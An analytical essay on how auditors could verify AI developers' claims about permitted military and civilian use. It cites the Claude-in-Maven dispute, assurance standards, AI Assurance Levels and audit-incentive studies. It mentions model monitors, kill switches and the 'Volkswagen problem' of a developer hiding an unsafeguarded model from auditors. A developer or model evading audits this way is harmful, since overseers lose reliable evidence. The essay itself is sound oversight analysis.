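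Some official approvals also don't show what anyone did with Claude. In June 2025, Claude was authorised for workloads at the highest levels of cloud security below classified work. The Department had earlier given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. These checks are demanding, but they concern whether the system and the company can protect information.

A company that relies on a payroll bureau for its accounts is the bureau's customer, so it can demand a report and take its business elsewhere if the bureau refuses. The company also has its own auditor, who tests the controls on its side. By contrast, an AI developer making a permitted-use claim has to ask for evidence from its distributors and customers, who pay it. The Department of War has no auditor whose job is to complete the developer's report. A list of customer-side controls therefore provides little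 assurance unless the contract requires the customer to operate them and lets someone check.

### Four controls for a military customer

A first set for the Department might read as follows. The time limits are examples.

1. Before anyone puts the model to a new use, a named official approves that use in writing. The approval states the purpose, the sources of data, the systems that will receive the output and whether the output is likely to single out US persons.
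2. Every person and every program with access to the model works under a current approval. When an approval ends, the Department removes the access within five working days.
3. The Department keeps each request and answer for two years, together with the user's identity and the number of the approval. The user's own unit cannot alter these records.
4. No output reaches a weapon's controls or a list of targets for attack until an identified person has accepted it. The system records what that person saw, how long they spent and what they decided.

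The first control is the most valuable because it creates a record of purpose. It also leaves the decision to a colleague inside the Department, which has already objected to giving a supplier that role. Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. An official could still approve surveillance under a harmless description, so an auditor would need to compare the approvals with the stored requests.

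The Department has proposed something close to a customer-side control. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), Michael wanted Anthropic's contract to record that the Department would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and would "monitor and retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", followed by the words "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those words were an escape hatch. They would also keep an auditor from establishing a breach, since a system with no override would comply if the Department judged an override inappropriate. The clause would be fairly easy to test if those words were deleted and a list of the systems were attached.

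### Claude inside Maven

The third row of the table is the starting point for Claude inside Palantir's Maven system, and evidence from the lawsuits fills in several of its cells. According to the District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic only provided the model to the Department or to a main contractor. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, and it could not access, alter or shut down the model once it was deployed. A deployed model did not change by itself. Anthropic could only train a new one, and the Department decided when to deploy it.

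Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. An auditor would want those scores early and would ask who could read them and whether anyone did.

Most of this evidence comes from a declaration that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, made to a federal court under penalty of perjury. Anthropic had an obvious interest in his account, because it was defending itself against the charge that it might sabotage its own model. The government had an equally strong interest in contradicting the account and had access to the systems, but it offered no evidence against it. The government first argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. By the end, it had stopped defending that argument and was relying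 on Ramasamy's description of the testing for its own case. Judge Lin treated the declaration as background and said her conclusion did not depend on it.

Anthropic told the Washington court the same thing in a 96-page filing on 22 April, saying it could not manipulate Claude on classified military networks, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company denied having any visibility into the deployed model or a "kill switch" for it.

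A contractual right to withdraw the model might not have helped either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. So on this route, the Department could cut off access, but Anthropic probably could not.

Other cells remain blank, including the one for who held the prompts. Palantir, Amazon, the Department or all three may have had them. The Decoder reports that Palantir had offered both Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier that would supposedly block certain applications. An auditor would have to establish whether Palantir ever ran it on Claude, and who saw the results. Palantir may not have looked very hard for prohibited use, since Albergotti says that, on principle, the company avoids controlling how the US government uses its technology.

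### Conflicting accounts of what Anthropic could see

The court record contradicts much of what people close to the dispute told reporters in February. An unnamed source told Fox News Digital, in a story carried by the local radio station WFMD, that Anthropic could see both classified and unclassified usage and was confident that all of it complied with its policy. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* cites one source who said much the same and another who doubted that Anthropic could see enough to be comfortable with every use. In early March, thezvi wrote, partly from private sources, that Anthropic's on-site engineers could monitor queries and that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests.

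Thezvi's and the court's accounts of the classifiers cannot both be right unless the system changed in between. The accounts of visibility may be partly compatible. Lin wrote that Anthropic had no "direct visibility". A cleared engineer might see queries on a customer's screen while helping to fix a problem, and partners might tell the company in general terms how customers used Claude. Someone could loosely call either visibility, but neither would give Anthropic a full record to search, and the company would learn only what its partners and customers chose to show it.

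The court record deserves more weight because its main source is a named witness who risked prosecution for lying, and the opposing side did not dispute the evidence. The February sources were anonymous and did not explain how Anthropic knew what they said it knew. Anthropic also had an interest in suggesting in February that it could tell whether customers obeyed its policy, and later in showing the court that it had no access. An auditor should therefore rely on neither version and instead check the network settings and the list of accounts that could open the logs.

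The parties agree on little even about a single operation, the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the military had used Claude during the raid as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did, or whether the military used it through Palantir. Albergotti writes that officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens, but thinks it played no meaningful part.

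Accounts of Anthropic's question to Palantir also differ. A Department official told Fox News that the Palantir executive who received it was alarmed and informed the Pentagon. In Albergotti's version, the conversation took place at a regular check-in between the companies, and the Palantir executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved. Anthropic's spokesman called that account false and said the company had had only "routine discussions on strictly technical matters" with its partners. Axios also quotes Anthropic as saying it works closely with partners to ensure compliance, and cites a source who said the company was confident that the military had complied in every case.

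If the officials are right, Anthropic asked Palantir, which supports the court record, because a company that could search the logs would not have needed to ask. If Anthropic is right, it never asked, and it must have had some other basis for its confidence. Neither account describes Anthropic checking a record of what Claude had done.

Under the carve-out method, a company has to monitor the subcontractors it leaves out of the report, and the simplest way to do so is a regular check-in where it can ask questions. Yet the Department counted such a question against Anthropic. A developer's contract with an integrator should therefore give the developer an explicit right to ask how its model is used, and the integrator's contract with the Department should acknowledge that right.

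### Whether a cloud model can direct a weapon

The map also helps to test OpenAI's argument that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains the reasoning behind this argument, which is that a weapon making its own decisions in real time could not work if it depended on a connection.

This is partly right, because an enemy can jam a radio link, and a missile in its last second of flight cannot wait for an answer from a distant server. But the Department's directive defines an autonomous weapon by whether it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, regardless of where the computer that selects them is. The D.C. Circuit similarly says that Claude could identify an object as a military target, decide that it meets the criteria for an attack and launch the strike. A weapon system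 can perform the first two steps in a data centre and send the order for the third over a network.

A drone could attack a vehicle without a person making the decision, even if the AI model runs only in the cloud. For example, the drone might send a photograph to a server every few seconds. The model identifies a vehicle of the type it was instructed to find and returns its position. A second program turns this into a flight path and an order to attack, which a simple autopilot on the drone carries out. The model may take several seconds to answer, which is too slow to dodge gunfire but fast enough to find a parked lorry.

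The link does not have to last for the whole flight. A model could choose the targets before take-off, and the drones could load the list and then fly without a connection. Whether this broke OpenAI's red line would depend on what people did with the list before launch. The same question arises when officers approve targets in seconds.

Anthropic considered a similar compromise in its negotiations and rejected it. According to The Atlantic, as relayed by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, the proposal would have kept Claude in the cloud, where it would analyse intelligence before operations but make no decisions to kill. Anthropic thought the line between cloud and edge had become "less a wall and more of a gradient". For example, a server in a vehicle close to the front could reasonably count as either. According to thezvi, Anthropic also believed the restriction would change little in practice,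 because the model would be in the cloud anyway.

An auditor would do better to ask whether the model's output can reach a weapon without a person acting on it than to ask where the model runs. To find out, the auditor has to list every program that receives the output and follow each connection until it ends at a screen or a machine. The fourth customer-side control above should have stopped any connection that ends at a machine. For those that end at a screen, the auditor needs records of what the person viewing it did.

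OpenAI's models can also reach the edge by a route that the Pentagon agreement does not cover, because the company has released some models with open weights that anyone can run on their own hardware. Shoker's *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* discusses a Bloomberg report that a Pentagon trial for building drone swarms was using OpenAI's open-source models. According to Axios, OpenAI's own bid in the Pentagon's drone software contest was limited to turning voice commands into digital instructions, and excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that the use would need to comply with OpenAI's usage policy. Shoker, who joined the company in 2021, points out that whether it complies depends on how one reads the policy. A voice tool in the chain of steps that leads to a strike may or may not count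 as helping to build a weapon.

OpenAI has no logs showing how people use its open-weight models. Yet its red line rules out using "OpenAI technology" to direct autonomous weapons, and that phrase covers every model the company has made. An auditor checking the red line as written would have to include the open models and report that OpenAI had no evidence of how they were used. To make a claim it could support, OpenAI would have to limit the wording to models it supplies under the agreement.

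## Choosing the kind of audit and the level of assurance

Once they have written claims and a map of the routes, the developer and the auditor can choose the kind of report. The auditor can give an opinion, a weaker conclusion or a list of findings, and can cover a single day or a whole year. The choice affects how much evidence the auditor needs and how far readers can rely on the result. The parties should decide before testing begins, because a developer that waited for the results could pick the kind of report that made them look best.

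Two sets of accounting rules are relevant, one international and one American. The international standards are ISAE 3000, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022), and ISAE 3402, reproduced in the institute's *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022). The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) writes the US equivalents, and AICPA (2026) lists the sections in force as of February. The AICPA's proposed revisions would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029 (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*), so an auditor covering 2026 or 2027 will most likely use the current rules.

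### How sure the auditor has to be

The strongest kind of report gives reasonable assurance, which the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group affiliated with AICPA, describes as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" (CAQ 2022). American accountants call the work an examination, and it requires as much confidence as an audit of a company's accounts. The auditor gives a positive opinion, such as "the classifier ran throughout the period, in all material respects". The assurance is not absolute because auditors test samples, any control can fail, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

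Limited assurance, which Americans call a review, is weaker. The auditor reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim is wrong. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor may examine fewer items, work from quarterly instead of monthly figures, and rely more on questions to staff than on tests of controls. The resulting confidence can range from slightly more than trivial to just short of reasonable assurance, so the report has to summarise what the auditor did.

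This wording is risky for a use claim. "We found nothing to suggest that anyone used the model for mass surveillance" sounds almost like a finding that nobody did, even if the auditor only interviewed six people and looked at monthly totals. The AICPA does require more than questions for a review, as Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* explains. But under the proposed rules, a reviewer would not have to obtain evidence that the information is accurate and complete. That would be a serious gap in a check of usage logs, because the prohibited requests may be in a log the auditor never received. An auditor who accepts a limited-assurance engagement on use should therefore agree at the start to test whether the logs are complete.

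American accountants have less choice, because the AICPA's rules do not allow a review of internal controls or of compliance with a contract. For these subjects, they have to offer an examination or agreed-upon procedures.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the parties write a list of checks, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. A finding might be "of 200 approvals selected at random, 188 stated a purpose and 12 did not". This kind of engagement is useful when the evidence is too thin for an opinion, and the reader learns exactly what the checks found. The disadvantage is that the parties choose the checks, so the practitioner could notice an unexplained user account and have no duty to find out who owns it. In an assurance engagement, the auditor decides what to test and may have to do more if something unexpected turns up.

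Readers cannot tell from the word "audit" which type of engagement they are getting. According to CAQ, parties whose contract calls for an audit may still agree that a set of procedures meets their needs. A developer that promised its customers an audit could therefore deliver a report with no conclusion in it. The contract with the auditor and any press release should name the type of engagement.

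ISAE 3000 links the level of assurance to the harm a wrong conclusion would do to the people relying on the report. The greater the harm, the more assurance they need, and in some cases only reasonable assurance is meaningful. Claims about mass surveillance and lethal weapons seem to be such cases. But a developer that cannot see its customer's prompts will not have the evidence to support a reasonable-assurance opinion on how the customer uses its model, even if readers need one.

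ISAE 3000 allows a separate conclusion on each part of a claim, so the parties can choose different levels of assurance for the four claims in a typical promise. An auditor can give reasonable assurance on the contract claim fairly cheaply, because the evidence is a small set of signed documents. The control and effectiveness claims also suit reasonable assurance if the auditor can get into the system. On the use claim, the auditor may be able to give only limited assurance for one route and no conclusion for another.

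### A single day or a whole period

The control and effectiveness claims correspond closely to Type 1 and Type 2 reports on a service organisation. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the company's description of its system is fair and whether its controls are suitably designed, both as of a single date. To judge the design, the auditor lists the risks and asks whether the controls would address them if they worked as described. Suppose a developer's only safeguard against surveillance is a filter that blocks prompts containing the word "surveillance". Even if the filter works perfectly, its design is inadequate because an analyst can ask for help with surveillance without using the word.

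A Type 2 report, which also covers how the controls worked over a period, must include the auditor's tests and their results, so a reader can see, for example, that 3 of 60 sampled flags went unreviewed. The company's description must cover relevant changes during the period. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor cannot do less testing this year because last year's results were good.

AUASB's *Types of Reports*, guidance from Australia's auditing standard-setter, explains that a client's auditor may use a Type 1 report only to understand the client, while a Type 2 report can also help the auditor respond to identified risks. The public should probably apply the same rule to permitted-use claims. A Type 1 report on OpenAI's safety stack would help people understand how the company intends to catch surveillance, but it would be poor evidence that the company had caught any.

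A Type 1 report is still a sensible first step when the controls are new. A developer that started recording approved uses in October cannot have a year of evidence by December. A Type 1 report can reveal a badly designed form before staff have filled it in 5,000 times. A Type 2 report can follow six months later.

An auditor would have to work under ISAE 3000 and borrow the two report types from ISAE 3402, because ISAE 3402 covers only controls that matter to customers' financial reporting. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is a SOC 2 report with added criteria on permitted use.

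AICPA is revising SOC 2 with AI in mind. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new points on topics including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a separate proposal on how companies describe their systems. In October, AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a certification for AI systems and agents, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from such systems, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

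Umesh's list of topics does not include what customers use a model for. Business risk is a different subject, because a customer can break a promise the company made to the public without the company losing any money. The parties will therefore continue to write their own permitted-use criteria. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware calls the early discussion of risks and criteria "scope negotiation". The term is accurate, and the fact that the scope is negotiated is a reason to publish the outcome.

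### What product certification adds

Accountants mostly examine what an organisation does, whereas product certifiers start with an object. Product certification looks attractive for AI because it deals with harm to people and continues after the sale. A hospital infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate, illustrates the method under the EU's Medical Device Regulation as adopted in 2017.

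1. The manufacturer states the pump's intended purpose: what it delivers, to which patients, and who operates it in what setting.
2. An independent certifier examines a sample pump and its technical documents and checks that it performs safely for that purpose. This is type testing.
3. The certifier inspects the production process, since one good sample says little about the ten-thousandth pump. It looks at how the factory checks parts, trains staff and handles defects.
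4. The certifier issues a certificate for that type of pump and that intended purpose, valid for at most five years.
5. The certifier returns at least once a year, and arrives unannounced at least once every five years. The trade calls these surveillance visits.
6. The manufacturer gets approval before making a change that could affect the pump's safety or its conditions of use.
7. If a pump seriously harms someone, the manufacturer reports it to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if the patient died.

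The manufacturer also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use it did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair needs to be safe for standing as well as sitting. A tired nurse may silence a pump's alarm and forget about it, so the alarm should restart by itself.

This idea applies well to AI. A developer that sells to an intelligence agency can predict that someone will feed the model a purchased database of people's movements. The developer should have to show what it did about this, and a policy forbidding it would be weak evidence, much like a label on the chair. An auditor can ask for a list of foreseeable misuses for each type of customer and check whether a control addresses each one. The method works less well when the misuse looks identical to the intended use, as with the aerial photograph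 of the damaged town, because a design change that stops one will usually stop the other.

The rest of the analogy has a more basic weakness, because a certifier needs an intended purpose to test against. A pump has one, but a general-purpose model gets its purpose from the customer, and that purpose may change from minute to minute. A certificate "for drafting, coding, translation, analysis and other lawful tasks" would exclude almost nothing. A certificate also covers the product, not its user. If someone deliberately poisons a patient with a certified pump, the certificate is still correct. The same would be true if an agency used a certified model for surveillance, so certification can support a control claim but not a use claim.

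Another problem is that a developer may replace its model, filters or system instructions several times while a single certificate is valid, whereas a pump design may stay the same for years. Re-approving every change would be slow, but without re-approval the certificate would soon describe a product that no longer exists. The EU's AI Act (2024) partly addresses this for systems that keep learning after sale by letting the provider describe certain changes in advance, which then do not require a new assessment. A developer and an auditor could agree on a similar list that includes routine filter updates but not the removal of a filter.

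Certification fits some military deployments better than civilian ones. On the classified networks where Claude ran, a deployed model did not change until the Department installed a new one, which is a natural time for re-approval. An integrator's finished application is also easier to certify than the model inside it. For example, a tool that marks damaged buildings on a map has a purpose someone can write down, so an auditor can test the tool against that purpose and notice when somebody connects it to a weapon.

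The AI Act assigns responsibility in a similar way. If a company gives a general-purpose AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the Act gives that company the provider's duties. A similar rule for permitted-use claims would make the integrator responsible for any claim about its own application and leave the developer responsible for the model.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

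The EU AI Act offers no ready-made audit for claims about military uses, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that someone sells or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers a private contractor working for an army as well as the army itself. Because it applies to the whole Act, including the ban on social scoring, an EU army could not use the Act to show that it respected a red line like OpenAI's on "social credit".

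The word "exclusively" leaves open what happens to systems that serve both purposes. Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, covers these cases, which are easiest to follow using the damage-mapping tool as an example.

- A company sells the tool only to armies. The Act does not apply.
- A company sells it to armies and to relief agencies. The tool falls under the Act, and the company has to comply, but an army may still use it for military purposes outside the Act.
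- A company sells it only to relief agencies, and an army later starts using it. The army's use is outside the Act.
- A company builds it for an army, and a fire service later borrows it. The Act applies to the fire service's use, and the fire service has to make sure that the tool complies.

In the second case, a European authority could inspect the product and find it compliant but have no power over the use that prompted the public promise. The developer could then truthfully advertise that its model complies with the AI Act, and a reader might assume that this covers use by military customers. Auditors should watch for such claims.

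Even for most of the high-risk civilian uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the Act relies on the provider's own assessment rather than an outside one. Separate rules for general-purpose models require developers to document their acceptable-use policies but not to prove that customers followed them. The Act does not prevent anyone from commissioning a voluntary audit of military use, but it gives the auditor no right of access.

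### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal written specifically for AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, runs AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside audits of leading developers. The paper argues that readers need to know how thoroughly an auditor looked, and it defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each adding to the access of the one below. The costs are loose estimates, and the readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026.

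| Level | Time | Access | Trust in the company's statements | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Largely taken at face value | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; incident records; staff interviews | Conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence, but the auditor assumes no active deception | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
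| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff; authority to examine anything | Little; the auditor can detect most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice by several teams | Almost none; designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

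Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the cutting edge. The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, but the forecast depended on investment in standard methods and in ways of protecting trade secrets. An auditor should check that both exist before offering an AAL-2 report. In January, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

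The upper levels exist largely because a company might cheat. In an April conversation, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker that programmed its diesel engines to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. Querying a model for a few weeks would not expose a developer that kept a second version with its safeguards removed. At AAL-4, the auditor could account for the developer's computing power and find the machines running that second version.

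The AAL names can mislead people who know the accounting terms. AAL-1 shares the label "limited assurance" with an accountant's review, but Brundage and colleagues accept that such work would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. An accountant can give reasonable assurance on one narrow statement, such as that a filter ran from July to December, whereas a higher AAL requires the auditor to cover more of the company and examine it more closely. A report on permitted use could state both an accounting assurance level and an AAL, for example reasonable assurance on the filter within an AAL-2 examination of the developer.

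Some of the framework applies directly to end use. The paper warns against "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor checks the best-behaved product and readers assume the rest are similar. The products that such an audit can miss include versions adapted for particular customers and models copied to a data centre that a customer controls. Claude Gov inside Maven was both, so an audit of only Anthropic's commercial service would have had this problem.

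Audit findings can also carry expiry conditions, which deal with changing models better than a five-year certificate does. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. They suggest checking slow-changing matters such as management yearly or half-yearly, checking decisions about models after each release or incident, and using continuous automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight. A finding on a permitted-use claim could assume, for example, that "the Department receives the model only through these two routes". If a third route opened, the finding would lapse without anyone having to withdraw it.

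The framework works less well when the customer might be hiding something, because all four levels examine the developer. At AAL-4, several teams could inspect a developer's data centres at short notice and still have no right to enter a defence ministry and see what an analyst did with the model's answers. The developer might be completely honest and not know either. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-4 would therefore greatly strengthen the evidence for the control claim but add much less to the evidence for the use claim.

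The paper also differs in subject matter, covering deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction. Its examples of misuse involve malicious people, such as hackers. An agency that lawfully analyses a purchased database is not malicious in that sense, even if the analysis breaks the developer's promise. The auditor could still cover this use, because the framework also checks companies against their own stated safety policies, but the usage policy would have to be included among those policies.

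One remedy would be to assign a separate level to each organisation. A report on Claude in Maven might have read "AAL-2 for Anthropic, AAL-1 for Palantir, no access to the Department". Readers would then see that the evidence was weakest for the Department, the organisation that knew what Claude was being used for.

### One developer, three engagements

Suppose a developer wants to claim that no customer used its models for mass surveillance of Americans during 2027. The developer sells to hospitals through its own service, to a state police force through an integrator whose tool summarises case files, and to a defence department on a classified network. An auditor who used the same type of engagement for all three would offer either too much assurance about the defence department or too little about the hospitals.

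For the hospitals, the developer holds the logs and runs the classifiers, so the auditor can examine both directly. A Type 2 report with reasonable assurance, covering all of 2027, would suit the effectiveness claim. Limited assurance under ISAE 3000 is probably right for the use claim. The auditor could test whether the logs are complete, look for unusual patterns and question a few hospitals about them, but would still have to infer the purpose of most requests. Hospitals also have little reason to run mass surveillance, so the lower level of assurance leaves less risk than it would elsewhere. If the use claim amounts to compliance with the hospitals' contracts, an American firm would have to choose between a full examination and agreed-upon procedures.

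The police route needs a different sequence because the integrator introduced its approval procedure only in January 2027. The auditor would issue a Type 1 report as of 31 March and a Type 2 report for July to December, leaving three months to fix any design faults. Both reports should use the inclusive method so that they cover the integrator's controls. Because the tool has a stated purpose, the auditor can also borrow some steps from product certification. The developer and the integrator would list foreseeable misuses, such as an officer asking for a summary of everyone who attended a protest, and the auditor would test the tool against them. The auditor would examine the tool again if a new data source were connected. The auditor should not give a conclusion on use until the Type 2 report is finished and the police have agreed to answer questions about purpose.

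On the classified network, an assurance engagement on use would probably end without a conclusion, since the developer cannot see the prompts and the department may not show them to anyone. Agreed-upon procedures are the better choice. A practitioner with the necessary clearance might carry out these four:

1. Compare the developer's and the department's copies of every contract in force during 2027 and report any difference.
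2. Compare the model versions on the network with the developer's delivery records.
3. Select 200 user accounts at random and report how many had a current, written approval that stated a purpose.
4. List every system that received the model's output and report which of them could pass it to a weapon or a watchlist without a person acting.

The results would give readers usable facts, such as "171 of 200 accounts had a current approval", but would not show that no surveillance took place. Because the developer and the department could agree on four harmless checks and leave out the awkward ones, they should publish the list before the work starts. The developer should also drop "no customer" from its claim or say plainly that the defence department is an exception, because a good result from the hospitals would not support a claim about every customer.

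The department could make a stronger engagement possible by taking over the claim about use on its own network, since it is better placed to support that claim. Government auditors could then examine the claim under the Government Accountability Office's professional standards for auditing US government bodies. The department may find it easier to open its records to these auditors than to a supplier's accountant, because they already work within government.

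## Appointing an auditor who is independent and cleared

An auditor of permitted-use claims has to be independent of both the developer and the customer, and has to understand AI systems and the controls around them. The auditor also needs a security clearance to work on a classified network. Few firms meet all of these requirements, and meeting one can make another harder to meet.

Most people who know how a developer's classifiers and logs work learned this while working for one. They may still own shares in that company or hope to return to it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period when they move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. They also suggest that firms subcontract or form consortia, since one firm may not have all the skills needed. An accounting firm could test whether a control ran all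 year while a small AI laboratory examined the classifier.

Independence from the developer's customer gets less attention, because most company audits do not need it. Shoppers, for example, have no influence over a supermarket's auditor. But a firm that earns $50 million a year advising the Department of War and $1 million auditing a developer has more reason to please the Department than the developer. It should therefore disclose its income from both.

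### The customer controls the clearance

In the United States, a firm can obtain a clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. The government then investigates the firm and its staff. Even a cleared person may see a classified record only if whoever controls the record agrees that they need it for their work.

In an audit of the Department's own use of a model, the Department would have a say at each of these points. It could decline to sponsor a firm it expected to be strict, or decide halfway through that the auditor no longer needed certain records. The auditor would have little recourse, because US courts have mostly declined to second-guess clearance decisions since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. The Department has already held against Anthropic a question about one operation. An auditor who knows this may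 decide not to ask a similar one, even if the Department never abuses its power over the audit.

Clearance also takes time. Anthropic's took 18 months, longer than the period most audits would cover. Firms that already have many cleared staff tend to have them because they work for the Department or its contractors, so the firms that could start soonest are likely to be the least independent of the customer.

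The parties can reduce this conflict but not remove it, because no government will let an outsider decide who reads its secrets. Before work starts, the contract could list the records the auditor will see, require the Department to give written notice if it withdraws access, and let the auditor disclose the withdrawal publicly. When auditors cannot get evidence they need, they call this a scope limitation and have to reflect it in their conclusion. An agency that does not use the model could sponsor the auditor. The auditor could also put uncleared specialists in charge of the method and the unclassified evidence, although they would have to trust their cleared colleagues' account of the rest. Government inspectors already hold clearances, but they work for the same government as the customer.

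### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from a two-year trial with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the trial, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the most polluting plants had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the plant and the regulator. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, although doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Auditors apparently reported some readings they had not taken.

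The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
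- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The gap was wider for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

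The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them, which suggests that the incentives made the difference, not the quality of the firms. But some false reporting continued, as a suspicious number of particulate readings still fell just below the limit.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Part of that estimate reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's habit of punishing mainly extreme violations. Plants at more than ten times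 the limit received a closure warning or had their power cut off over 70% of the time, but plants slightly over the limit rarely did.

The trial was too small to test each change separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began at the start of the second year, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without auditing more accurately, and even with some checking, an auditor who hopes to be rehired still gains from a reputation for leniency.

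### What carries over to AI

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can likewise look for a lenient one. Back-checks would also work for claims about controls. A second firm could repeat a fifth of the first firm's tests, for instance by drawing its own sample of flagged requests and checking whether anyone had reviewed them.

Claims about use are harder to back-check. Two auditors can measure the same chimney, but the customer may be the only one who knows the purpose of a request. If both auditors relied on the same misleading explanation from an official, they would reach the same wrong conclusion, and a bonus for agreement would reward them for it.

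There are also far fewer AI developers than plants in Gujarat, and only a handful of firms could audit them on classified networks. Random assignment among three firms would do much less to prevent a cosy relationship between developer and auditor than one might expect. The plants cut their pollution because a regulator that received accurate reports could cut off their electricity. An accurate report on military use of AI would have less effect unless somebody with comparable power acted on it.

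### PIP and the announced visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants. EU rules at the time let a manufacturer choose its own certifier, and PIP chose the German testing company TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking the implants. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010, the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

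Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown it was not using approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court thought regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the rules required.

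The EU court ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, although the rules allowed it to do all three. But a certifier that came across evidence of a problem had to do everything necessary to meet its obligations. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the duty to withdraw an undeserved certificate would be "a dead letter". The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could claim compensation from a careless certifier. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon had already held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had ruled the other way.

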